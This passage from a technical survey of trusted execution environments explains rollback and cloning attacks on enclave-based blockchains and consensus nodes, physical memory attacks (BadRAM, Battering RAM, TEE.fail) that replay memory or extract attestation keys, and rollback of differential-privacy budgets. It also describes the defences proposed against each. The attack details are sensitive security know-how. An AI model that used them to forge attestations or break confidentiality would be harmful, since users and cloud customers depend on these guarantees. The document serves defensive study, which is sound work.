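For most users, such a loss would have no lasting effect, because their phones keep a copy of the secret and can store it again with a new group of servers. Signal handles software updates the same way, since enclaves with different code cannot exchange data. Each phone moves its own secret, and the old and new servers run side by side for about 90 days. After a total failure, users would lose their secrets only if they lost their phones before the secrets were stored on the new servers.

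## Blockchains Built on Enclaves: Rollback and Duplicate Copies in Practice

Signal's servers enforce the guess limit by agreeing on a log of guesses. A blockchain is also a log that computers agree on, but its copies are stored on computers with many different owners. It groups transactions into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the previous one. This design makes a blockchain look like a ready-made state continuity module, because an enclave could record its latest state there and the enclave's host could not roll the record back.

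Many blockchains run smart contracts, which are programs that the nodes execute on shared data, so every node can normally read that data. A contract inside an enclave can keep secrets from the node that runs it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that operators also use trusted computing to build blocks, and now build nearly half the blocks on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, this way.

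### Why the enclave still depends on its host

An enclave receives blocks through its host. If the chain has reached block 120, the host can deliver the first 100 and stop. Those blocks are authentic and correctly linked, so they pass the enclave's checks, just as an old sealed file would.

*The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) discusses several ways to deal with this. The enclave can contact several nodes in the hope that at least one is honest, but the host also carries that traffic and can cut it off. It can take part in the agreement protocol, as Microsoft's CCF does, but this adds a lot of trusted code. Or it can state in each reply which block it processed last, so that the client can compare that with the current block. The client then needs a connection to an honest node.

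On some blockchains, even an honest host has to roll the enclave back. Under proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, two nodes can extend the chain in different ways at about the same time. Nodes eventually adopt the longer branch and undo the transactions on the shorter one. Brandenburger, Kapitza and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchain and Trusted Computing*, conclude that contracts with secrets need a blockchain whose decisions are final. Without finality, an enclave must accept some rollbacks as normal and cannot distinguish them from an attack. Given enough time, a host that isolates the enclave could also produce valid blocks of its own.

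Such forks also threaten Narrator, whose enclaves register on a blockchain. Wilde and colleagues point out that during a fork, a host could register two enclaves on the same machine, one on each branch.

### The sealed-bid auction

Brandenburger and colleagues worked with Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain platform for groups of known organisations. Computers called peers execute the contracts and store the ledger, and a separate ordering service sets the final order of transactions.

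Their example is a sealed-bid auction. Bidders place encrypted bids on the ledger, and only the contract's enclave has the key. The enclave should reveal the winner after bidding closes and nothing before then. Suppose that Alice has bid 700 dollars and that a peer's operator is secretly working with Bob:

1. The operator gives the enclave a state that contains Alice's bid and a trial bid of 512 dollars from Bob, and asks it to evaluate the auction.
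2. The enclave names Alice as the winner, so the operator learns that Alice bid at least 512 dollars.
3. The operator discards the result, resets the enclave to the state before Bob's bid, and tries again with 768 dollars.

Each trial halves the range. If bids are whole dollars from 1 to 1,024, ten trials reveal Alice's exact bid, and one trial is enough if the result includes the winning amount. Bob can then outbid Alice by a dollar. The operator gets the enclave to reveal the bid by repeating operations and changing their order, without decrypting any bids or tampering with the enclave's code.

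Fabric's design makes this easier. Most blockchains order transactions before executing them, but Fabric's peers execute a transaction before it reaches the ordering service. The result doesn't affect the ledger until a client submits it for ordering, so a peer can execute a transaction, read the output and discard it.

### A barrier on the ledger

The proposed fix has two parts. The first adds another enclave to each peer, the ledger enclave, which tracks the official state. It accepts only blocks that the ordering service has signed, in numerical order with no gaps, and stores a hash of every value on the ledger. When the auction enclave reads a value from the peer's disk, it sends the ledger enclave a nonce and receives a signed reply with the expected hash. The peer therefore cannot give the auction enclave an invented state that contains a trial bid.

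The second part is a barrier. The auctioneer first submits a transaction that closes the auction, and the contract does not evaluate the bids until that transaction is on the ledger. After that, the contract accepts no more bids. The operator can still evaluate the closed auction repeatedly, but always with the same bids and the same result.

The peer can also still reset the ledger enclave to an older sealed state. Brandenburger and colleagues call the remaining guarantee "security up to resets". If the ledger has passed through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ, and *F* is the contract, a malicious peer can obtain

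*s*\* = *F*(*s*ₖ, *t*\*)

for any past state *s*ₖ and any transaction *t*\* it likes, but nothing more. This is harmless for the auction, because every state before the barrier refuses to evaluate and every state after it has the same bids. A simple PIN checker would need a barrier for every guess, because the peer could otherwise try every PIN against a single state. Each contract's developer has to work out where such barriers belong.

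The prototype ran on three peers with a single trusted ordering node. Evaluating an auction took about 20 percent longer than in an unprotected contract when there were few bids, and about 10 percent longer when there were many. End-to-end throughput for submitting bids was 80 to 95 percent of the unprotected version's. Throughput for the first step alone, in which a peer executes the transaction, fell to 55 percent in one test, largely because the two enclaves communicated through a slow Fabric interface. The trusted code was about 5,000 lines, compared with at least 100,000 for a whole peer.

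The security argument is informal and assumes that nobody can roll back the ordering service. A real deployment would have to establish this, since the operator of a single ordering node might be able to roll it back.

### Five vulnerable systems out of 29

Wilde and colleagues examined how existing systems connect enclaves to blockchains. They started with 41 platforms from a curated list and an earlier survey. They dropped those that had no enclave implementation, no English documentation or only an archived codebase, which left 28, and added one more, Ten. All 29 use SGX. The systems rely on four kinds of defence, and many combine several:

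| Defence | Systems | Stops rollback | Stops cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enclave keeps no changing state | 16 | Yes | Only if the program is deterministic |
| The enclave picks a new identity at each start | 7 | No | Yes, if someone tracks which identities are valid |
| A fixed group of clients compares what each has seen | 2 | Yes | Only if the program is deterministic |
| The blockchain orders or stores the state | 21 | Yes, if the enclave sees the latest blocks | Only if the program is deterministic |

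Five of the 29 were vulnerable, four to cloning alone and one to both cloning and rollback. Three of these five were running publicly or had a public test network, and each of the three failed in a different way.

Phala runs each contract in an enclave that usually belongs to one operator. Clients can read a contract's state directly from the enclave, which is free and faster than a blockchain transaction. At the time of the study, the network answered more than 800,000 such queries a day. An operator could start a second copy of the enclave, stop giving it new blocks, and send clients' queries to it. The reply contained the client's nonce, which showed that the reply was new, but it did not identify the block the state came from. Phala's enclaves reported their progress to the network about every 45 seconds, but this did not expose the attack because the up-to-date copy kept sending the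 reports while the outdated one answered clients.

On the Secret Network, a client's query named the contract's address outside the encrypted part of the message. Someone between the client and the node could therefore change it to the address of a duplicate contract with the same code but a different history, and the duplicate would answer. In a demonstration on a test network, a client asked for a counter that stood at 2 and received 1. The attacker did not have to clone the enclave, because every node runs every contract and both contracts therefore ran inside the same enclave.

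Ten bundles transactions and records them on Ethereum. Each enclave draws a random number, and the lowest number wins the right to propose the next bundle. Operators pay a fee for each enclave they register, but one could register a single enclave and clone it afterwards. With *k* copies against *m* other enclaves, the chance of winning is

*k* / (*k* + *m*).

Running ten copies of an enclave instead of one raises the operator's chance of winning against nine other enclaves from 10 percent to about 53 percent. Rolling back an enclave would not help the operator, because each bundle refers to the current Ethereum block and the network rejects bundles that refer to an old block.

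The first two flaws let an attacker mislead clients who read a contract's state, and the third gave an operator an unfair share of control over transaction order. None exposed the network's keys. The harm from a wrong answer depends on what the client does with it. Wilde and colleagues ran their attacks only on test networks, against contracts they had set up themselves.

Wilde, Gruel and colleagues reported the flaws to all three teams on 10 July 2024. According to their project page, *What are TEE-based Blokchains?* (2025), Ten acknowledged the problem within three weeks and said it would take steps. Phala and the Secret Network acknowledged theirs in April 2025 and were then still working on fixes.

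### Why a counter may not stop cloning

Ten's developers dealt with rollback but left their system open to cloning. So did the developers of the three applications with counters that Briongos and colleagues found. A counter detects an old file, but it doesn't detect a clone that starts from the newest file.

Suppose an enclave runs a lottery, and its latest state file and its counter are both at version 8. The host starts five copies of the enclave from that file. Each copy confirms that the file matches the counter, then draws a winner. The host publishes the result it prefers and discards the other four. The counter check can't detect this because no copy loaded stale state.

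A counter can stop this if the program uses it before and after the draw as well as at start-up. Wilde and colleagues describe a protocol called Proof of Luck, in which each enclave advances the machine's counter before drawing a number and checks it again before releasing the result. If several copies run at once, each advances the counter, and all but the last to do so find an unexpected value. As with Sawtooth, the protection depends on when the program reads and advances the counter. It also requires a hardware counter, which most SGX machines no longer have.

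The number of the latest block shows how far along the chain an enclave has read, but it is even less help against clones, because two copies can read the same blocks and still draw different random numbers. Instead, each enclave can generate a new key pair when it starts and sign its results with the private key. The lottery's clients agree in advance on one public key and reject results from any other copy. However, an enclave with a new key can still load an old file, so a program that keeps state also needs protection against rollback.

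### What correct integration costs

Some of these problems have simple fixes. The Secret Network can prevent the address change by putting the contract's address inside the encrypted part of the query. For Phala, Wilde and colleagues recommend that every reply include the number of the latest block the enclave has processed, and that enclaves exchange their progress reports directly, so that an isolated copy can detect that the reports have stopped arriving. Clients then have to keep track of the current block themselves. A host could still withhold the newest block briefly, because clients have to allow for ordinary delays.

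Recording every change of state on the chain gives stronger protection but is slow. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds and Bitcoin about every 10 minutes, so a PIN checker that waited for a new Ethereum block after each guess could handle only five guesses a minute. Systems avoid this delay by grouping their updates or by using a faster blockchain with known members. Tesseract, a currency exchange and one of the 29, keeps its clients' balances in memory and settles on the chain once a day.

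Creating a new identity takes little computation, but someone has to maintain the list of valid identities as machines join, crash and leave. If that list is on a blockchain, the enclaves again have to get its latest version through their hosts.

### How a restored node votes twice

In all these cases, the blockchain itself was sound. But if the nodes that maintain a shared log also run in TEEs, rolling one back can corrupt the log.

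Many such systems use Raft, as Signal does, or a similar protocol with an elected leader. These protocols divide time into numbered epochs, and each node may vote once per epoch. A candidate needs a majority, so there can be only one leader per epoch, provided that every node remembers its vote. Take three nodes, A, B and C:

1. In epoch 5, A stands for election and C votes for it. A becomes leader with two votes out of three.
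2. A writes a payment at position 40 of the log. C confirms it, so the payment is final.
3. C's host restarts it from a file saved before the vote.
4. B, which has lost contact with A, also stands in epoch 5. C votes again, and B becomes leader too.
5. B writes a different payment at position 40, and C confirms that one as well.

Two clients now hold confirmations of conflicting payments. Every node ran the correct code, and the attacker rolled back only one of them.

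### How Chimera recovers a node

*Chimera* groups the earlier defences into four types, each with a drawback. A node can protect every update with a trusted counter, but advancing one in a TPM takes about 97 milliseconds. A restarted node can rebuild its state from the other nodes' memory, but they have no record of how it voted, so it cannot take part for several epochs. The group can add nodes to tolerate rolled-back ones, but this slows every operation. Finally, the restarted node can join as a new member, but it must then copy everything from scratch.

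Chimera uses a trusted counter to protect a node's epoch and vote, because these change only at elections and no other node has a reliable copy. It treats the log differently because the log changes constantly and a majority of nodes hold every final entry, so a restarted node can get what it lacks from the others.

The counter and the epoch always advance together, one step at a time. To vote in epoch 5, a node advances its counter to 5, seals its vote and only then sends it. After a restart, there are two possibilities:

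- If the sealed file matches the counter, the node restores its epoch and its vote.
- If they differ, the node cannot tell whether the host supplied an old file or the power failed between the two writes. It takes the epoch from the counter and does not vote in that epoch.

Advancing a counter first would normally risk a permanent lockout, but here the counter's value is the missing epoch number, so the node loses at most one vote. In the example, C would restart with its counter at 5 and a file from epoch 4. It would refuse to vote for B and would have to recover the entry at position 40 before rejoining.

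A leader that crashes can also resume without waiting for the others to replace it. A second counter records that it was the leader. The leader moves to a new epoch and asks for replies from a majority, and each reply counts as a vote. It then adopts the most up-to-date log among the replies, which includes every finalized entry because any two majorities overlap.

The Chimera team tested a version built on Braft, an implementation of Raft, with 21 nodes in Intel TDX virtual machines. They stopped ten nodes, each with 5 gigabytes of log, and measured how long one took to return:

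| Recovery method | Time |
|---|---|
| No rollback protection | 6.15 s |
| Counter for every update | 6.32 s |
| Chimera | 6.43 s |
| Rebuilding from other nodes' memory | 24.53 s, plus a wait of two epochs |
| Joining as a new member | 117.02 s |

Chimera's recovery time depends on a shortcut in which the node reloads its own log and rejoins before catching up with the leader. Without the shortcut, recovery took about 18 seconds. Protecting every update with a counter makes recovery as fast as the shortcut does, but slows normal operation because each log entry then needs extra rounds of messages.

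In the smallest group, on a local network, Chimera handled 68 percent more transactions than the version with no rollback protection. Most of this gain comes from writing the log to disk in the background instead of waiting for each write. Writing in the background is safe only while enough nodes keep running, because a power cut to all of them could erase entries that clients already regard as final. Over a simulated long-distance network, where sending messages takes most of the time, the gain was about 10 percent.

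*Chimera* includes proofs that two leaders cannot share an epoch and that final entries survive, and a model checker found no counterexample within the range it searched. The proofs assume that the counter never goes backward, that no more than *f* of the 2*f* + 1 nodes fail or fall under an attacker's control at once, and that the membership never changes. In the prototype, the counter is a software service based on a later version of Narrator, so it also depends on other machines.

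Cloning is outside Chimera's scope. The paper suggests preventing it with a TPM, but the design itself does not stop a host from running two copies of one node. Each copy could then try to cast that node's vote.

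## BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail: Attacks on the Memory of a Running Machine

The protocols for stored state assume that a program's memory is safe while the program runs. ROTE's helpers keep the latest counter values in memory, Nimble's endorsers keep the ledger tails there, and Signal's enclaves keep their guess counts only in memory. But most of that memory is on modules outside the processor, which anyone who can open the server can reach. Three attacks published since December 2024 let such a person break a TEE cheaply.

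### How the original SGX detected old memory

A TEE's processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules. Suppose the PIN checker keeps its guess count in memory, and an attacker copies the encrypted block while the count is zero. After ten guesses, the attacker writes the copy back. If the processor accepts it, the count is zero again. The program has not restarted, so nothing triggers a check with a state continuity module that its state is the latest.

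An authentication code beside each block does not prevent this, because the attacker can copy the code along with the block. The original SGX, released in 2015, used a tree of counters instead. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, describes how it worked:

1. Each block has a 56-bit counter that changes at every write.
2. The processor uses the counter and the block's address in the encryption, so the same data never produces the same ciphertext twice.
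3. It computes an authentication code that covers both the ciphertext and the counter.
4. The counters and codes are themselves in ordinary memory, so each level of the tree authenticates the level below. The top of the tree stays inside the processor.

If the attacker restores an old block and its code, they no longer match the counter. If the attacker also restores the counter, it no longer matches the next level up, and so on to the top of the tree, which the attacker cannot reach. The top protects memory against rollback, as a state continuity module does for files.

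The processor had to check part of the tree at every memory access. The tree and codes added about 25 percent to memory use, and all the enclaves on a machine shared at most 256 megabytes. Intel's engineers explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) that each extra level multiplies the protected memory by eight. Server SGX now covers up to 512 gigabytes per processor, 2,048 times the old limit. A tree covering that much memory would need four more levels, and at the same overhead the tree and codes would take up about 128 gigabytes. Intel left the tree out of server SGX and later dropped the original version of SGX from its desktop and laptop processors.

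### What the server designs kept

De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *BadRAM*, compare what the memory encryption alone guarantees in each design:

| Design | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server SGX | Yes | No | No |
| Intel TDX | Yes | Yes | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | No | No |
| Arm CCA | Yes | No | No |

The newer designs rely on access rules for the rest. The processor blocks the host's software from writing to a TEE's memory, so a hostile hypervisor cannot put an old block back. AMD says SEV-SNP helps prevent this kind of replay. Johnson and colleagues state that server SGX protects against replay by software but not by hardware. Against a hardware attacker, it keeps data confidential only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once and cannot watch it change.

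Access rules can also fail without a hardware attack. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes CacheWarp, a software attack on SEV-SNP that restored recently changed data to its previous value. According to the survey, AMD's updates have dealt with most attacks on memory.

TDX checks memory integrity with a 28-bit authentication code, but it stores the code in the memory modules with the data. An attacker who could restore earlier copies of both together would pass the check, although the equipment for this would be harder to build than any described below.

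### Same data, same address, same ciphertext

Without counters, the encryption depends on only three things:

*c* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *d*),

where *k* is the memory key, *a* the address and *d* the data. As long as the machine keeps the same key, writing the same data to the same address always gives the same ciphertext *c*.

An attacker who can write to memory can therefore replay old contents. For example, if the attacker saves the ciphertext of a guess counter when the count is zero and later writes it back to the same address, it decrypts to zero again. An attacker who can only read memory can still compare ciphertexts taken at different times to learn whether the data has changed or returned to an earlier value.

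An attacker can extract a cryptographic key just by comparing ciphertexts. Some signing programs repeatedly load one of a small set of precomputed values, selected by a few bits of the secret key. The attacker works out which ciphertext belongs to which value, watches the sequence, and recovers the key a few bits at a time. Programmers often write such code so that its timing and pattern of memory accesses don't depend on the key, but the ciphertexts still reveal which value was loaded.

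### BadRAM: a module that misreports its size

The access rules are based on memory addresses. If a second address, called an alias, refers to the same location in a memory module, the host can use it to reach data that the rules are supposed to protect.

BadRAM creates aliases by making a memory module report more memory than it has. The processor then uses the extra addresses, which lead to memory that other addresses already use. The equipment costs about $10. The attacker needs physical access to the module only once and can do the rest remotely. A cloud employee or someone in the supply chain might have that access. At least two modules on sale did not lock the relevant settings, so software alone might be able to change them.

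De Meulemeester and colleagues could alter and replay encrypted memory on SEV-SNP, and they used replay to defeat attestation. When a confidential virtual machine starts, AMD's security processor records a digest of its initial contents, which later appears in the attestation report. The team started a modified virtual machine and replaced its digest with an old one from the genuine version, so the report matched the genuine version even though the modified one was running.

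The original SGX detected replayed memory, but a BadRAM attacker could still see where an enclave was writing. Server SGX and TDX stopped BadRAM by searching for memory aliases at boot.

The researchers told AMD in February 2024. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, published that December, announced firmware for its third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors that performs a similar search. The attestation report now includes a flag showing that the search found no aliases. Customers should require this flag, because otherwise they may accept a machine that never ran the search.

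### Battering RAM: honest at start-up, malicious later

Checking for aliases at start-up cannot detect those created later. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham exploited this with an interposer, a circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. The interposer passes signals through unchanged while the machine starts, and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that this allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory".

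The board cost less than 50 euros and works on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5. It broke both SGX and SEV-SNP. Intel acknowledges that it gives an attacker arbitrary read and write access to SGX memory and can expose attestation keys. Someone has to install it on the motherboard, which KU Leuven says could happen through maintenance staff or government surveillance. The university also warns that the attack leaves no trace.

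Neither AMD nor Intel issued a fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) places the attack outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. Intel did not assign the attack an official vulnerability number for the same reason, but recommended an integrity mode in newer Xeon processors as extra protection against aliases. Those processors use DDR5, so the mode does not protect the DDR4 servers that the researchers compromised.

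### TEE.fail: stealing the attestation key

The third attack works on DDR5 and only reads memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their interposer with second-hand equipment for under 1,000 dollars. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about 170,000 dollars. They compared ciphertexts while an Intel enclave made a single signature, and recovered the key used to authenticate a machine's SGX and TDX attestations. Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date.

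Whoever holds this key can produce valid attestations for any program on any computer, with no TEE involved. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the consequences on several real systems:

- On BuilderNet, which builds Ethereum blocks inside TDX, a dishonest operator could read secret settings and trade ahead of users without detection.
- They ran AI software outside any TEE while passing the attestation check for NVIDIA's confidential computing, using an attestation borrowed from another computer's GPU.
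- They read a node's private key directly from a Secret Network enclave, which gave access to the master key that protects every contract on that network. This attack did not need a forged attestation.

TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a program in a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a device attached to the memory bus.

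Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD also rules out a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

| | BadRAM | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken platforms | SEV-SNP | Server SGX, SEV-SNP | Server SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
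| Memory | DDR4, DDR5 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | About $10 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Physical access | Once, to a module | To install an interposer | Interposer in place during the attack |
| Replays memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect on attestation | Forged reports | Exposed keys on SGX | Extracted keys on SGX and TDX |
| Vendor response | Firmware fix | Out of scope | Out of scope |

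Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the encryption in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic. One academic design, *SecDDR* (2022), encrypts the authentication codes on their way to and from memory, using counters that the processor and the memory module keep in step. This avoids the tree, but memory manufacturers would have to add logic to their chips. *SecScale* (2024) also aims to restore replay protection to servers with large memories.

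### Attacks from 2026 that need less access

Several attacks from 2026 require less access or target other components. An attack from the University of Birmingham uses software to rewrite the size information on some consumer memory modules, then uses the resulting aliases to bypass the isolation in Windows 11. Tom Chothia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that earlier attacks of this kind needed a screwdriver and "this one just needs a script". *DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) uses aliases to attack Arm's TrustZone, the TEE in many phones, from an ordinary program without access to the operating system's kernel. Neither attack targeted a server TEE, but both weaken the assumption that aliasing requires physical access to the machine.

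Software alone can also expose attestation keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports such an attack on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, which extracts the root seed for the key that signs attestation reports. The signing key depends on both the chip's secret and the firmware version, so an attacker with the root seed can pose as a machine with the latest security fixes.

A physical attacker can also reach the latest version number when it is stored in a separate chip. *Hello Again* (2026) examines flash chips with built-in monotonic counters, which Intel and AMD use to stop rollback of stored state. One manufacturer's chips leaked the key that authenticates the counter. AMD's use of the counters had a flaw that allowed an attack even when the chip was sound. The goal was to guess Windows Hello PINs by brute force, much as in the PIN checker example.

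### How these attacks defeat a state continuity module

A state continuity module that runs in a TEE can fail in two ways. In the first, an attacker replays the module's own memory. If an attacker restores an old copy of the memory where a Nimble endorser holds the ledger's tail, the endorser signs an old position, as one with broken isolation could, even though it still runs genuine code with a genuine key. In Rollbaccine, an attacker could restore an old disk block along with the matching hash in memory, and the block would pass its check.

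This would be difficult. The attacker would have to find the right blocks in memory and restore a consistent set of them while the program is running, and the processor's cache may still hold the newer values. The three teams demonstrated their attacks on attestation and secret keys, not on a counter service. ROTE and Signal's service can also tolerate a few such rollbacks.

Forged attestation is the greater danger. With one extracted key, an attacker can run fake endorsers as ordinary programs, and requiring more endorsers does not help because the attacker can create more. The attacker can buy a server of the right type and extract the key at home, without access to the provider's data centre. TEE.fail can therefore defeat rollback protection on machines the attacker has never touched, even though it does not replay memory.

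Signal's use of three kinds of hardware helps protect it against these attacks. Forged Intel and AMD attestations could compromise two of its groups, but none of the attacks targets the third, which runs on Amazon's Nitro enclaves.

### When "out of scope" is a sufficient answer

The vendors' reply is accurate. Intel had described the limits of server SGX in 2021, and AMD's paper on SEV-SNP excluded attacks on the memory connection of a running machine. AMD justified the exclusion partly by calling such attacks very complex and resource-intensive. Attacks using equipment that costs 50 euros or 1,000 dollars have disproved the claim about resources, so the strength of the reply now depends on who has physical access to the machine.

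A TEE that can't withstand physical attacks on its memory is enough for a company that trusts its cloud provider to guard the building and vet the staff, and wants protection from a compromised hypervisor, a remote administrator or other customers. The company still has to check that its program runs in that building, because an intruder in the provider's software could otherwise redirect the company to a fake TEE elsewhere that presents a forged attestation.

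Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is inadequate when the person with the machine is the adversary. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the purpose of a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Excluding physical attacks leaves the customer dependent on whoever runs the chip. Nimble and ElephantAgent exclude them, so they protect customers against a provider that misuses its software, but not against one willing to physically tamper with its servers.

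Blockchain networks that admit any machine with a valid attestation are the most exposed, because an attacker can join using hardware kept at home. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how WireTap, an earlier attack on DDR4 servers, obtained an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes. The WireTap team used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network and received the secret seed that its nodes share. They advised such networks to stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted nodes.

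Chuang and colleagues report that several networks are now adding checks that a machine is in a known data centre, and suggest accepting only listed processors in secure locations. Intel says that platform owners can support such checks by identifying the certificates of the machines they control. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their own machines. For a rollback service, a list of approved processors would stop an attacker from creating endorsers with a key from an unlisted machine. The customer then has to trust whoever maintains the list, and the owners have to keep attackers away from the listed machines.

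## ElephantDP and MammothDP: Rolling Back a Model in Training

A program that trains a model on private data, such as patient records, can run in a TEE so that the host never sees the data. But the host does see what the program releases, and statistics and trained models can both reveal individual records. Differential privacy limits this leak by adding random noise to each result, enough that the result would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing. Formally, a method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *R* of results,

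Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *R*].

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. Every further release leaks a little more information. Basic composition, the simplest way to account for this, adds up the ε values of all the releases. The data owner therefore sets a privacy budget, and the program rejects any query that would take the total above it. The program has to keep track of how much of the budget remains, just as the PIN checker has to keep track of its guess count.

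### Spending the same budget twice

Suppose an answer carries noise with a standard deviation of 10 and uses the whole privacy budget of ε = 0.1. The host restores the old budget file after each answer and asks the same question 100 times. If the program draws fresh noise each time, averaging the answers reduces the standard deviation to 10/√100 = 1. The total privacy loss can reach 100 × 0.1 = 10. At ε = 10, a result may be 22,000 times as likely with a person's record as without it, so the guarantee is practically worthless.

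Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Do Not Forget*, carried out this attack on SGX hardware. Their test program kept its budget in an encrypted and authenticated file and answered questions about 1,000 census records. Whenever the budget ran out, the attacker killed the program and started a new copy with the original file. At ε = 0.5, a single answer about income had a relative squared error of about 0.25, and averaging more answers, up to ten, reduced the error.

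Only one of the nine existing systems they compared saved its budget to permanent storage, and it had no defence against rollback. The others either kept the budget in memory, where an ordinary crash erases it, or had no overall budget.

### ElephantDP: saving the answer before releasing it

ElephantDP, the system that Jin and colleagues built, handles the eighth query as follows:

1. The program computes the noisy answer and subtracts its cost from the budget.
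2. It encrypts the query, the answer and the new budget, signs them together with the number 8, and writes the file to the host's disk.
3. It sends a digest of the file to a state continuity module, which accepts number 8 only if it currently holds number 7.
4. Once the module confirms the update, the program releases the answer.

If the program crashes between steps 2 and 3, it completes the update after the restart, as an application does with Nimble, and sends the saved answer. Recomputing the answer would add fresh noise and give the host a second sample to average. Because the program saves its answer, it need not be deterministic, whereas Memoir requires determinism. If the host runs two copies of the program, the module accepts version 8 from only one, and the other stops without releasing anything.

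Jin and colleagues prove on paper that an attacker learns no more than it would from a trusted operator who tracked the budget honestly. When three enclaves served as the module, an update took 1.4 milliseconds, and queries took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long as in a system with neither a TEE nor rollback protection. If the module's record is lost, the data owner has to set a new budget without knowing how much of the old one was left, and may restore budget that the program has already used.

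### Timing a computation that never finishes

ElephantDP advances its counter after the computation, so it limits how many answers the program releases but not how many it computes. Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) point out in *MammothDP* that a host can therefore submit a query, record how long each part of the computation takes, and kill the program before step 2. Neither the disk nor the module has changed, so the host can repeat this as many times as it likes without using any of the budget. Every run starts from the latest state, so a check for stale files cannot detect the attack.

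Running time can reveal whether a record was in the training data. Kirschte and colleagues trained 500 models on sets of three records and another 500 on sets that differed in one record. The training method satisfied differential privacy at ε = 0.1. Using only the total running time, an attacker could recognise the extra record 29 percent of the time when it was present, with false alarms in 0.2 percent of other cases. From the models alone, an attacker with the same false alarm rate could have recognised it only about 0.22 percent of the time. A single record affects the running time unusually strongly in a set of three, so the leak from a realistic dataset would be much smaller. But a host that can repeat the measurement without limit can also detect small differences. If random variation in the timing is 100 times as large as the difference, averaging about 10,000 runs reduces it to the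 same size as the difference.

Jin and colleagues had excluded side channels from their threat model and warned that information could leak if someone interrupted the program before it updated the budget, so their proof still holds under its assumptions. But the host that ElephantDP is meant to resist is also best placed to measure running times.

### MammothDP: committing to the data before training

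MammothDP trains gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. It is designed for tabular data from several owners, such as hospitals that contribute to the European Health Data Space. It uses Memoir's hash chain to limit the computation itself. Suppose the program has trained on seven batches of data and the module holds the hash *h*₇:

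1. The data owners check the program's attestation and send it the eighth batch.
2. The program opens its sealed state and checks that the hash inside equals the one in the module.
3. It seals the batch and saves it to the disk.
4. It computes *h*₈ = *H*(*h*₇ ∥ batch) and writes *h*₈ to the module.
5. It trains the model on the batch and subtracts the cost from the budget.
6. It seals the new state, which includes *h*₈, and saves it.

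By the time training starts, the module has already moved on to *h*₈. The host can still kill the program during step 5, but it cannot then train on a different batch from the old state. The sealed state has five parts:

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Model | The trees trained so far |
| Budget | The privacy loss that the owners still allow |
| Seed | The source of all random numbers in training, including the noise |
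| Password | Lets the program read and write the module |
| History | The hash of all batches so far, which shows whether the state is the latest |

The program derives the seed and the password from random numbers that all the data owners contribute at the start, so the host cannot predict them as long as one owner is honest. Honest owners refuse to contribute again once they have sent training data, which prevents the host from deleting everything and starting over with a full budget. If the host resets the module with its own password, the program's next read fails and the program stops.

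If the power fails during step 5, a recovery routine like Memoir's repeats the training only if the saved state and batch together produce the hash in the module. The same seed then produces the same noise and the same deduction from the privacy budget.

### What MammothDP leaves to other protections

The host can trigger the recovery routine as often as it likes by crashing the program. Kirschte and colleagues argue that repeated recoveries give the host only a timing trace it already has. That would be true if timing measurements were exact, but they vary, and the host can average out the variation by repeating the same run. The argument therefore depends on the training code leaking very little.

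The researchers rewrote the code so that its branches and memory accesses do not depend on the data, and a testing tool found no remaining dependence in either. They also replaced arithmetic instructions whose speed depends on the numbers involved. The running time also reveals the number of records, which differential privacy is supposed to hide, so data owners pad their datasets with a random number of dummy records. Rollback protection only keeps the host from collecting more information through extra runs, so even one permitted run would leak information without these measures.

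MammothDP also appears to be vulnerable to cloning. ElephantDP requires a module that compares version numbers before it accepts an update, whereas MammothDP needs only one that supports reads and writes, such as an ordinary TPM. The host could start two copies from the same state and let both pass the check in step 2 before either writes to the module. It could then give them different batches, one of which might come entirely from dishonest data owners. The published algorithms do not appear to stop both copies from training. The security analysis covers old, missing and forged files, but not two copies running at once. A module that replaced its stored hash only when that hash matched the expected old value would prevent this attack, although not every standard chip can do that.

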